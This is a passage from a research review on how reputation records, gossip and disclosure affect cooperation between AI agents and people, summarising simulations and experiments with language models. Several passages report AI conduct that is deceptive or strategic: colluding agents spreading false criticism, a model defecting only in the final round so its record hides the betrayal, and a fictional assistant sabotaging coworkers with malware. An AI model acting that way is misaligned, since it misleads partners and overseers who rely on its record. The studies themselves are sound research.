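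Sharing opinions more widely can also make outcomes less equal. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) varied how widely ten learning agents shared opinions in a game called Harvest. The agents gather apples, which stop growing back in places where none are left, and can temporarily knock each other out of the game. They gathered about 50 apples each without reputations and more than 110 with them. Harvests were largest, but also most unequal, when everyone shared opinions with everyone else. Wu and Silva suggest that agents with bad reputations then became targets for everybody and had little chance to recover. When agents shared opinions only with those nearby, they kept most of the gains without becoming less equal.

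These agents received a direct reward for having a good reputation, on top of their apples. The reward depended on the average opinion in the whole population, even when agents did not share their opinions. In a second game, a prisoner's dilemma, agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds no matter how widely they shared opinions. Defecting gained them 1 point, while having the best reputation instead of the worst was worth 2 points per round. The experiment therefore helps compare ways of spreading opinions, but it cannot show that reputation would motivate an agent whose only reward is what it earns from its partners.

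### AI agents among human-like learners

Adding AI agents to a population changes who gets help and who judges others' actions. Pires's *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) summarises a model in which everyone has a public reputation. Simulated people adopt successful strategies, while each AI agent follows a fixed one. AI agents that help players with good reputations and refuse those with bad ones raise human cooperation. Agents that help everyone lower it, because people can defect and still receive help, and agents that never help can destroy it.

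The model also included prejudice, where people assigned all AI agents a fixed reputation regardless of their conduct. The agents promoted cooperation less when that reputation was bad and more when it was good. A bad reputation can therefore weaken the benefit even if the agents behave exactly as before.

Pires and Santos then modeled private reputations, under which cooperation among people had nearly vanished. They assumed that all copies of the AI agent share one opinion of each person, as if they used a common database. An agent that helped only people it considered good restored cooperation. Under image scoring and simple standing, only a small share of encounters had to be with the agent. Stern judging and shunning required a larger share, but nearly everyone cooperated once that share passed a threshold.

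The AI agent succeeds because it meets many people and judges them by how they treat it. It counts itself as a good partner, so it gives a bad mark to anyone who refuses to help it. This lets it identify constant defectors more reliably than people can, and it withholds its help from them until defecting no longer benefits them. Most people then find it best to help everyone and leave punishing defectors to the AI agent.

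Other strategies do not have this effect. Under image scoring and simple standing, AI agents that helped everyone reduced cooperation between people, and agents that refused everyone did so in most cases. Under shunning, people disagreed more about each other's reputations even as cooperation rose.

The results also depend on how people judge the AI agent itself. Pires and Santos cite research suggesting that people judge machines by what they do and other humans more by what they intend. They modelled this by having people judge the AI agent by image scoring and each other by another rule. When the other rule was simple standing, this reduced cooperation compared with using one rule for both. It made cooperation harder to achieve with stern judging and easier with shunning. In general, the AI agent increased cooperation more when people judged it leniently.

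No human subjects took part in this work, and the people in the second model never imitate the AI agent. The agent also keeps paying to help others, whatever it receives in return. Pires and Santos measured success mainly by how often people helped each other, so their results don't show whether a company would want to run such an agent. A principal would need to earn back the c it pays each time its agent helps someone, or be willing to subsidise the population.

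### Language models as judges

On a real platform, an LLM might write the reports, summarise them, or decide whether a refusal was justified, and it then applies its own assessment rule. Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two models from 2025, to approve or disapprove of actions in a three-player public goods game. The prompt gave the reputations of all three players and called the two actions "X" and "Y", so that the models would not react to the words "cooperate" and "defect". The researchers put each situation to the models 50 times.

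With only this information, both models judged much as image scoring would. They tended to approve of contributing and disapprove of holding back, almost regardless of who the other players were. The researchers then added one of two kinds of background to the prompt. One described the common features of the leading eight, and the other explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free riding, and that defection could sometimes be acceptable. Both made the models more willing to approve of withholding help from bad players, especially when both other players were bad. When only one was bad, the models approved of a good player holding back in a minority of cases.

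Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving to protect a group from free riders. But their benchmark was the theoretical rule, which is harsh on the innocent third player, who loses a contribution because of someone else's record. A human judge might hesitate too. The results are more worrying for simple decisions like A's, because an LLM that judges by image scoring will lower people's reputations for refusing to cooperate with known cheats unless instructed otherwise.

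GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged actions alike, but other models judge differently. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) let agents built on eight LLMs comment publicly on their partners' actions. Most praised cooperation. After a defection, however, step-by-step reasoning models mostly criticised the defector, while ordinary chat models mostly made neutral comments. If clients use different models to interpret a provider's history, private disagreement may therefore return even though the history is public.

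### Public gossip in ALIGN

In ALIGN, LLM agents build reputations through messages in a public log. After each encounter, the agent that witnessed its partner's action posts a message about it in one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Before acting, an agent reads the log along with its own past experiences and reflects on how to maximise its long-term payoff. No central authority computes a score, and each agent decides for itself whom to trust.

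Zhu and colleagues tested ALIGN mainly in a donation game in which no pair met more than once, which rules out direct reciprocity. The agents' instructions described them as self-interested and the game as endless, with a discount factor of 0.99. The comparison agents made decisions in the same way but could not write or read gossip. The table shows how often agents helped, averaged over five runs, with the standard error in percentage points.

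| Model | Type, as classified by Zhu and colleagues | Without gossip | With ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | chat | 0% | 94% ± 2 |
| GPT-4o Mini | chat | 36% | 99% ± 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | chat | 8% | 60% ± 22 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | chat | 0% | 94% ± 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | reasoning | 0% | 100% ± 0 |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 0% | 98% ± 2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | reasoning | 0% | 73% ± 16 |
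| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | reasoning | 0% | 69% ± 24 |

Cooperation rose with every model, in six cases from zero. This is unusually direct evidence that public information can make self-interested AI agents cooperate, since the agents had no earlier dealings with their partners. Still, results for three of the models varied widely between runs. Each agent also had only four chances to help in a run, although its instructions described the game as endless.

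Zhu and colleagues argue that better reasoning makes models more sensitive to incentives. Without gossip, helping brings no return, and none of the reasoning models helped. When the game had a known last round, in which selfish players have no reason to help, the reasoning models mostly refused even with gossip, while some chat models went on helping. Cooperation also generally rose with the weight agents gave to the future, especially among reasoning models. But reasoning models were not consistently more cooperative than chat models when gossip made helping worthwhile. GPT-4o Mini, a chat model, did better than three of the four reasoning models.

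Cooperation fell sharply when the researchers replaced gossip messages with a bare 0 or 1, unless the agents knew that 1 was the positive signal. Even when they knew, several models did worse than with full messages. Unlike a single digit, a message can explain why one agent refused another.

The system also withstood some bad behaviour. Agents gradually stopped helping a newcomer who always defected and never gossiped. In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than these two, because they checked public messages against their own experience and discounted the false ones.

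### Reputation and broken links in RepuNet

RepuNet also lets agents choose their partners. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems; 2026), Ren, Fu and colleagues put 20 agents built on GPT-4o mini into a network. After each encounter, an agent writes one assessment of its partner and another of how it thinks others see it, and scores both from −1 to 1. It then decides whether to form or keep a link to that partner for future encounters. It can also gossip to a third agent, which may cut its own link to the subject of the gossip. The third agent can't form a new link with an agent it has never met, even if the gossip is favorable.

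The researchers used a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game in which the trustee could break a promise about how to divide the proceeds. The comparison agents had memories and could interact through the network, but did not form reputations or gossip. The figures below show the average share of cooperative behaviour in the last five rounds of five runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
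|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation greatly increased cooperation, while gossip added only two to four percentage points. Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20% when they removed either reputation alone or the whole system, but their figures for gossip without reputation are 26% to 46%. These figures are also noisy, with reported margins of 21 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 34 in the investment game.

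Gossip may have added little because agents mostly used it to praise reliable partners and seldom to warn about unreliable ones. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of it was positive. Praise also could not help a good agent find new partners through the network, because listeners could not form links with strangers.

Zhu and colleagues criticise RepuNet for including altruists from the start. Ren and colleagues did make some agents prefer collective welfare and others prefer their own gain. The altruists alone cannot explain the high cooperation, because cooperation collapsed when the researchers removed reputation and gossip. But they may have been the first cooperative partners that other agents could learn to trust and link to. The experiment therefore doesn't show that RepuNet would work in a population of purely selfish agents, which is the case ALIGN was built to test.

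RepuNet agents could meet the same partners again, which is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in public records. Without gossip, an agent's opinion of a partner came only from their own dealings, and cooperation was still between 81% and 96%. Most of the improvement can therefore come from direct experience and the freedom to leave bad partners. Writing an assessment of its own reputation may also have reminded an agent to behave well, but the researchers did not test this separately from its assessments of others.

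## How people treat AI partners they can identify

Real participants bring their own habits and beliefs to a game with a machine, unlike the simulated people in Pires and Santos's models. In many experiments, they cooperate less with a partner they believe is a machine than with one they believe is human. Researchers call this the machine penalty. If it arises because people expect machines to treat them badly, a machine's good record could correct that expectation, but the record will do little to increase cooperation if people simply care less about harming a machine.

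### Passing a bot off as human

What a partner is and what people believe it is can affect cooperation separately. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) measured both effects in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. Their 698 online participants played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. Half played with a person and half with a bot running S++, an algorithm that learns within a few rounds, rewards cooperation and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers told about half of the participants the truth about their partner and the others the opposite.

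On average, participants cooperated with bots 46% of the time and with humans 41% of the time. Cooperation between two humans declined over the game, while bots kept their partners' cooperation steady. But participants who thought they were playing with a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, which cancelled out the bots' advantage. Bots that passed as human did better than real humans, but bots identified as bots did worse, at least until late in the game, when cooperation between humans had fallen to the same level.

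Labeling a partner as a bot made no significant difference to cooperation in the first round. In the second and third rounds, after participants had seen their partner act, they cooperated significantly less with a supposed bot than with a supposed human, whatever the partner had done. If readers of public records react in the same way, an AI agent will need a better record than a human to get equal treatment. However, these participants had seen their partner's actions themselves, and people may react differently to a list of other people's experiences.

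The gap remained through all 50 rounds. The researchers told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human, but these participants behaved much like those who had not received the advice. The bot's learning may have contributed to the gap. S++ lowers its payoff estimate when its partner defects, and then becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. Participants defected more against bots that disclosed their identity, and these bots lowered their estimates further, so participants who started out prejudiced may have had little chance to see how well a bot could cooperate.

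### Mistrust and exploitation

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 people in the United States from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. Each participant played one game, either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. In the trust game, the first player could stop at 30 points each or trust the second player. The second player could then choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Participants knew whether their partner was a person or an AI agent. The researchers made the AI agent cooperate as often as people had in the same role.

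| Share who cooperated | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

American first players trusted an AI agent as readily as a person. Second players, who chose after their partner had already trusted them, were much less likely to share the gains with an AI agent than with a person. Only 34% shared with the AI agent, even though it posed no risk to them. Karpus and colleagues call this behavior "algorithm exploitation."

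In Japan, the difference between 66% and 56% could be due to chance. That does not prove that Japanese players treat both kinds of partner equally, but the penalty among second players was significantly smaller there than in the United States. Players who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers collected the Japanese data in the summer of 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so attitudes in both countries may have changed since.

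A public record of the AI agent's conduct would not have stopped the American second players from exploiting it, since they already knew that it had cooperated with them. Such a record might even make exploitation easier by showing people which agents always cooperate. A record of the second player's own conduct could discourage her. Taking all 100 points earns her 30 more than cooperating would, so she would refrain if she expected to lose more than that in later deals. However, this requires future partners to object to her exploiting a machine, and they may not if they feel as little guilt about doing so as the American players did.

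The AI agent's principal may also lose money. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) let ChatGPT make decisions for one participant in each pair. That participant still received the resulting payoff, so anyone who treated ChatGPT badly hurt a real person. In the main experiment, 2,905 people played five games, including the stag hunt and the ultimatum game. In the stag hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone gets less than one who plays safe. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing.

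| Participants' decisions | When a human decided for the partner | When ChatGPT decided for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Chose the most common option in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |
| Average offer in the ultimatum game | 4.81 | 4.53 |

The stag hunt result indicates mistrust, since a player gains nothing by defecting on a partner who cooperates. Participants also rated the AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than humans, but they were mostly mistaken. In *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, Petrova (2026) reports that ChatGPT usually made cooperative and generous choices. A record of those choices would have given participants a reason to trust it.

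Karpus's American first players showed no such mistrust. They had heard that the AI agent was being developed to respond to the outcomes of its decisions much as people do, which may have reassured them. When the use of ChatGPT was disclosed, Dvorak's participants had to make two decisions in each game, one for a human partner and one for ChatGPT, which may have prompted them to treat the two differently.

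When participants could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards people. This gives people who use an AI agent a reason to hide it. Participants let ChatGPT decide 38% of the time when their partner would take this into account and 41% of the time when the partner could not know. Tailoring ChatGPT to its user's personality, based on seven short questions, did not remove the penalty.

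### Agents that always cooperate

If people exploit machines that never retaliate, an agent's willingness to withhold cooperation might earn it better treatment. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* with 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. The students played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and the two players exchanged messages before choosing. Some students played with each other, and others played with agents built on GPT-4 that had one of three personas. The cooperative agent aimed to help its partner, the selfish agent to maximise its own points, and the fair agent to balance its own gain against the common gain, with a slight preference for its own.

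When students knew they were dealing with machines, they cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other students. They cooperated significantly less with selfish agents, and also with cooperative agents, even though the latter consistently cooperated and kept their promises. The difference was about half a standard deviation for cooperative agents and nearly a full one for selfish agents.

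Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment without telling students whether their partners were humans or machines, and the main results were the same. The poor response to cooperative agents therefore depended at least partly on how the agents talked and acted, not only on the label.

The fair agents sometimes broke their promises, mainly to avoid risk or an unequal outcome. Wang and colleagues argue that this helped the agents, because people respect a partner who is willing to cooperate but stops when others take advantage. Their evidence is a curve showing that students cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises. However, the researchers did not vary promise-breaking separately from the personas, which also differed in writing style, so the curve can't show that breaking promises caused the cooperation.

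Students who met fair agents gave higher estimates of how often other students cooperated than any other group, including those who played with people. Estimates from students who met cooperative agents were split, perhaps because some expected others to return the agents' cooperation and the rest expected them to exploit it. A public record of how other people have treated an agent might also affect people's expectations, because readers could infer from it what is normal.

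An AI agent's perfect record of cooperation may therefore be less useful than it looks. People who see it learn that they can safely cooperate with the agent, but also that they can defect on it without consequence. A record of cooperating with honest partners and refusing known cheats would give them a reason to behave well. This agrees with Pires and Santos's simulations, in which AI agents that helped everyone often reduced cooperation among people. Wang's students could not see such records, so they had to judge each new machine by its messages and their experience with earlier ones.

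### Choosing between human and AI partners

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided who played with whom. On a freelance site, clients can choose their partners, and AI agents compete with people to be chosen. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies that recreated this competition with 975 participants from the United Kingdom and the United States.

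The study used a trust game adapted for three players, a selector and two candidates. The selector starts with 10 points and can keep them or invest them in one candidate. An investment triples to 30 points, and the chosen candidate returns any amount from 0 to 30. Before choosing, the selector can send the same question to both candidates, and all three players see the answers. The candidates then commit to a return without knowing whom the selector will choose. At the end of the round, all three see the selector's choice and the return each candidate committed to.

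Each group had five selectors and ten candidates. In mixed groups, five of the candidates were bots running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The bots received the rules and a persona but no advice on strategy, and they could not learn between rounds. The game shuffled players after every round and kept them anonymous, so a selector could learn how candidates in her group tended to behave but could not recognise an individual.

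In the first study, selectors didn't know which candidates were bots. Bots returned an average of 19.1 points and humans 11.4. The bots' returns also varied less and matched their promises better. Selectors could in principle have easily told the two apart by their messages, which averaged 120 characters for bots and 48 for humans. A selector who always picked the candidate with the longer message would have chosen the more profitable candidate 76% of the time. In the second half of the game, real selectors did so only 63% of the time.

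Selectors invested in bots in 41% of rounds and in humans in 45%, but the difference was not significant. They expected 13.7 points from bots, which was more than five points too low, and 12.8 from humans, which was slightly too high. Jiang and colleagues fitted a learning model to these beliefs and concluded that selectors confused the two kinds of candidate. After a disappointing return from a human, selectors also expected less from bots, and after a generous return from a bot, they also expected more from humans.

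Participants in the second study played ten rounds and were told that some candidates could be bots. Half of the groups also saw an icon identifying each candidate as a human or a bot. The third study used the same design but lasted 18 rounds. The table shows how often selectors invested in each kind of candidate. In the remaining rounds, they kept their points.

| | Invested in a bot | Invested in a human |
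|---|---|---|
| Study 1, identities hidden, all rounds analysed | 41% | 45% |
| Study 2, labels shown, first two rounds | 36% | 53% |
| Study 2, labels shown, second half | 54% | 39% |
| Study 3, identities hidden, second half | 50% | 41% |

Labels put bots at a disadvantage at first, even though selectors did not expect lower returns from them. In the first two rounds, selectors expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.1 from humans, which was not a significant difference. The early disadvantage therefore came from a preference for human partners, which a better record might not have removed. Later, the labels helped selectors track the returns from each kind of candidate. Selectors raised their estimates of the bots' returns, although the estimates remained too low, and started to choose bots more often than humans.

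In the third study, bots again overtook humans when partners were labeled. They also did so when identities were hidden, so selectors could eventually learn to prefer bots without labels. When selectors stopped investing in humans, they switched to bots if partners were labeled, but more often kept their points if identities were hidden. Selectors who predicted returns less accurately were more likely to stop investing.

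### What happened to the human candidates

Human candidates did not become more generous when they competed with bots. In the second study, human candidates in groups with labels returned less as the game went on. Selectors chose them less often, but they kept more from each investment, so their payoffs did not fall. In the 18-round study, keeping more did not make up for the lost investments, and human candidates earned significantly less in the second half of the game. Their earnings fell both with and without labels, so labels alone cannot explain the drop.

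Some of the decline might have happened without any bots. Candidates in the first study's all-human groups also attracted fewer investments in the second half, although their payoffs stayed stable over that shorter game. The 18-round study had no all-human groups, so it can't show how much of the fall in payoffs was due to the bots.

Every investment created 20 extra points, whichever candidate received it, so moving an investment from a human to a bot changed only how the gains were divided. With the returns from the first study, a selector gained about 8 points by choosing a bot, while the human candidate lost the 19 points he would have kept. The bot kept 11 points, which in a real market would go to its principal.

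The bots returned so much that they earned no more than humans, even though selectors chose them more often. If selectors chose a bot 54% of the time and it returned 19.1 points, it would earn about 6 points per round, while a human chosen 39% of the time who returned 11.4 would earn about 7. This comparison is rough because it combines figures from two studies. Still, a principal who wanted profit would have good reason to tell the bot to return less. Jiang and colleagues found similar generosity in most of the other models they tested with the same instructions, and they warn that companies may train future agents for other goals.

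Participants in these studies saw labels but never an individual's history. This matters most for generous human candidates. When one human returned more, selectors raised their opinion of all five humans in the group, so four competitors shared the benefit. Jiang and colleagues point out that human candidates could improve their standing only by collectively returning more, and that each had an incentive to leave this to the others.

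Individual histories could let generous people benefit from their own behavior. In the first study, human returns had a standard deviation of about 6.5 points within a round, so a human one standard deviation above average returned almost 18 points, nearly as much as a typical bot. If those differences persisted from round to round, selectors who could see histories could find the generous humans. They could also find generous bots without labels, which might avoid the initial bias that labels caused. The experiment did not test either effect because it included no individual histories.

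### When people cannot single out the AI

A label can affect how people treat an AI agent only if they can treat it differently from other partners. *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) tested a situation where people couldn't single out the AI. Groups of three people and one bot played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each player received 100 tokens per round, and the software multiplied the common pot by 1.5 before dividing it equally among all four players. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was an AI and others that it was human. The bot contributed everything, contributed nothing or matched the group's average from the previous round.

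The 236 participants in the analysis contributed about 40 to 50 tokens at first and 30 to 40 by the end, with no significant difference between the two labels. Mutzner and colleagues write that their data rule out a label effect larger than about four tokens. In a single prisoner's dilemma after the game, participants also cooperated about equally often under both labels. Almost one in five had doubted the description of their group, but excluding them changed the results little.

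Mutzner and colleagues conclude that group behaviour, not the identity of its members, drives cooperation. But participants saw only the group's total contribution, so they couldn't tell what the AI player had given, and they couldn't punish it separately. A player who held back one token saved 0.625 tokens and took 0.375 from each of the other three members, two of whom were human. Holding back tokens to exploit the AI would therefore have taken twice as much in total from the humans as from the AI.

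The bot's strategy also had little effect, even though one bot gave everything and another gave nothing. The experiment had only about 13 groups for each combination of label and strategy, so it could have missed moderate differences between strategies. Still, the weak effect suggests that participants did not respond much to one member's behavior when they saw it only as part of a total.

The result is therefore compatible with the penalties that Karpus and Dvorak found in games with a single partner. It suggests that the penalty may disappear when an AI agent is one member of a group and everyone's contributions are hidden. Publishing individual contributions would reveal free riders, but it could also let participants treat the AI player differently. For example, if participants could exclude or fine members, they might treat an AI free rider more harshly than a human one.

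### A legal duty to disclose

Operators may have to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Jiang and colleagues note that Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires disclosure of AI involvement. This kind of disclosure tells people that an AI is involved, but not how it has behaved in the past.

Much of the evidence suggests that labeling bots as bots reduces cooperation, at least in the short term. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues considered whether society might sometimes allow bots to pass as human to avoid this loss. They compared the idea to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen. But people would have to agree to such a policy in advance, because a bot can't ask someone's permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot.

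It is less certain how much disclosure reduces cooperation in the long term. Ishowo-Oloko's participants still cooperated less with labelled bots after dozens of rounds, while Jiang's selectors came to prefer labelled bots within ten rounds. This difference may be due to what people could learn about the bots. S++ responded to its partner, so a participant who often defected got a less cooperative bot, whereas GPT-4o returned generous amounts regardless of earlier rounds. Jiang's selectors also saw the returns of humans and bots side by side, which made it obvious that the bots were more generous.

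Accurate histories could speed up this learning, because a client could see hundreds of earlier deals before making her first. Disclosure would then do less harm at first, at least where people penalise AI agents because of mistaken expectations. But the selectors in Jiang's first two labelled rounds avoided bots without expecting less from them, and the American players exploited AI agents that had just cooperated. Better information might not change either behaviour. Labels also help people recognise AI agents that behave worse than humans, so a higher rate of cooperation isn't enough to justify hiding the labels.

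### What a robot did to someone else

Public records depend on indirect reciprocity, which requires people to respond to how a machine treated somebody else. Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*, tested this with children aged eight to ten. Each child watched a robot play a stag hunt with another child, then played with the robot. The researchers had privately told the other child to cooperate, and had programmed the robot to cooperate in half of the sessions and keep its toy bricks in the other half.

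Of the 58 children who saw the robot cooperate, 81% cooperated with it, compared with 36% of the 58 who saw it keep its bricks. The robot had never done anything to the observing children, so the difference of 45 percentage points must come from the single act they saw, which was directed at another child.

However, this game tests trust more than a willingness to reward good behaviour. A child could keep her three bricks or cooperate, which would leave her with five if the robot also cooperated and none if it didn't. A child who only wanted bricks would therefore cooperate if she thought the robot was more than 60% likely to do the same. Seeing the robot's earlier choice helped her estimate that chance. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same child would do better to defect even if she were certain that the robot would cooperate.

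The children's response could still give a machine an incentive to cooperate. At these rates, a robot that always cooperates gets five bricks from 81% of the children who have seen it cooperate. That averages about four bricks, compared with three for a robot that always keeps its bricks. In the researchers' simulations, two of three simple learning algorithms learned to cooperate under these conditions, and the third needed a larger reward.

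The experiment had no comparison group with a human in the robot's place, so it can't show whether a machine's good conduct leads to as much cooperation as a person's. The researchers varied what the robot did, but every child saw it act.

None of these experiments compares people who can read an individual partner's history with people who cannot. Such a comparison would need to include both human and AI partners and show labels to only some participants. Without human partners, it could not rule out that a history increases cooperation with everyone and leaves the machine penalty unchanged. A good history should shrink the penalty if it comes mainly from mistrust. If it comes from people's willingness to exploit AI agents, it should shrink only when their own treatment of those agents is also recorded.

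### When one AI's act affects the others

When people don't know an AI agent's history, they may judge it by what other AIs have done. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) studied this in *The AI Double Standard*, using two experiments based on a story about an assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted its coworkers' work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software. Participants then rated how likely the assistant and others like it were to act morally or immorally.

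About 720 people took part in the first experiment, where the assistant was either a human or a chatbot. The assistant's misconduct damaged the reputation of assistants of the same kind in general, with no significant difference between humans and chatbots. In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name, and participants rated AIs or humans in general. An AI's misconduct still damaged the reputation of all AIs, but a human's did not damage that of all humans.

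Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are. They cite 13 experiments by Longoni and others on government welfare programmes, with more than 3,000 participants. In those experiments too, an AI's failure lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than a human's failure lowered their opinion of other humans. In Manoli's second experiment, however, participants judged the individual AI less harshly than the individual human, even though they blamed other AIs more than other humans.

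These participants rated characters in a story and had no money at stake, so the results do not show how much less they would cooperate with other AIs. Some generalisation is reasonable, because one agent's failure is evidence about other agents that run on the same model. It is much weaker evidence about an agent with a different model and different instructions, yet participants in the second experiment extended their judgment to AIs in general.

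Shared blame also weakens the deterrent to cheating. If one agent cheats and all AI agents lose some business as a result, the cheating agent's principal keeps the whole gain but bears only part of the loss, and honest agents lose business for something they did not do. Individual records can shift more of the loss back to the cheating agent if readers give them enough weight.

A simple model shows how this would work. Suppose a client believes that AI agents in general behave well with probability m, and that she gives this belief the same weight as k observed acts. If an agent's record shows g good acts out of n, she estimates the chance that it will behave well next time as

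(k × m + g) / (k + n).

In an invented example, k is 10 and m falls from 80% to 50% after news that another AI agent has cheated its clients.

| The agent's own record | Estimate before the news | Estimate after the news |
|---|---|---|
| No acts | 80% | 50% |
| 10 acts, all good | 90% | 75% |
| 90 acts, all good | 98% | 95% |

The news hardly changes the client's estimate of an agent with a long record, but it lowers her estimate of a newcomer as much as her estimate of AI in general. A client with a stronger belief about AI in general gives less weight to an agent's own record. If k, the strength of that belief, is 100, her estimate for the agent with 90 good acts still falls from 89% to 74%.

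Naming the AI did not stop blame from spreading to other AIs in Manoli's second experiment. A name identifies the culprit but doesn't show how other AIs behave. In the model, an honest agent's own record of good acts protects it, so clients need to see honest agents' records as well as the cheater's.

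## How AI agents behave when records are visible

When records are public, AI agents can treat partners differently based on each partner's reputation, which gives partners a reason to behave well. Agents can also change their own behaviour because others will see it. An agent may do one without the other. For example, it may avoid partners known to cheat but still cheat whenever that benefits it.

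### Responding to a partner's reputation

De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the first response in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*. Language models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. Each player got 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 2. Before the first round, the researchers described the partner's reputation as cooperative, competitive or unknown.

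The partner was a script with one of two strategies. The generous script always repaid cooperation and was lenient towards defection. The extortionate script often exploited cooperation, but cooperated just enough to encourage the model to keep cooperating. After each round, the model also saw a picture of the partner's face, whose expressions followed a friendly, hostile or neutral pattern.

The first study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which answer without a separate reasoning step. Each model played 702 games. Average cooperation was 58.5% with partners who had good reputations and 33.4% with those who had bad ones. These averages also include people who had played the same game in an earlier experiment, so they are not exact figures for the models. The paper also gives 33.4% for extortionate partners, but its other averages imply that this figure should be below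 28%, so the error is probably there and not in the reputation result.

The second study used three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. They cooperated 61.9% of the time with well-reputed partners and 41.5% with badly reputed ones. The partner's actual behaviour mattered far more. The models cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. The newer models also differ from the older ones in their training, and the researchers asked the newer models to explain every decision, which may have changed their choices.

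The older models sometimes reacted to reputation even when it was irrelevant. The researchers also tested the models on a harmony game, in which cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, and their partner's reputation still affected their choices. The newer models always cooperated. Some of the older models' caution towards partners with bad reputations may therefore have been a reaction to an unfriendly description, with little connection to the payoffs.

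People reacted to reputation much less than the older models did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect size of reputation was 0.016 for people, 0.14 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.17 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.66 for GPT-4o. Part of this difference may be because repeated runs of one model vary less than different people do, which raises the effect size.

In smaller tests with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 rarely cooperated with partners who had bad reputations, even when those partners were generous. Llama 4 and Kimi-VL sometimes cooperated less with partners who had good reputations than with unknown ones. Two models might therefore treat the same agent very differently after reading its public score.

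In these experiments, models received a description of the partner's character, supposedly based on a questionnaire, but no history of the partner's behaviour. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of social behaviour, used something closer to a real record. In each single-round prisoner's dilemma, models saw their partner's recent acts and a score from −5 to +5, which added one point for each cooperative act and subtracted one for each defection.

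The experiment covered five small open-weight models, three of which reason before answering. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with partners who scored at least +3 than with partners who scored −3 or less. For the other two models, the difference was 37 points. Defecting gave a higher payoff in a single round whatever the partner did, so the models' own payoffs cannot explain why they favoured partners with good scores. As in image scoring, a partner's score falls even if it defected only against cheats.

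### The last round

The table shows how often players in de Melo's experiments cooperated in the last round (round 20) with a partner that had been generous throughout. It combines the results for all facial expressions.

| | Good reputation | Unknown reputation | Bad reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 57% | 53% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 71% | 65% |
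| GPT-4o | 98% | 98% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 67% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o cooperated with only 19% of partners with bad reputations after 19 rounds of generous treatment. A false bad reputation could therefore harm an honest partner for a long time, even when the agent reading it has plenty of evidence that it is wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in all 90 of these games and GPT-5.2 defected in all 90. Yet GPT-5.2 had mostly cooperated in earlier rounds with generous partners whose reputation was good or unknown. An agent that cooperates 19 times and defects once, when its partner can no longer respond, has an average score of 95%, which does not show the timing of the defection.

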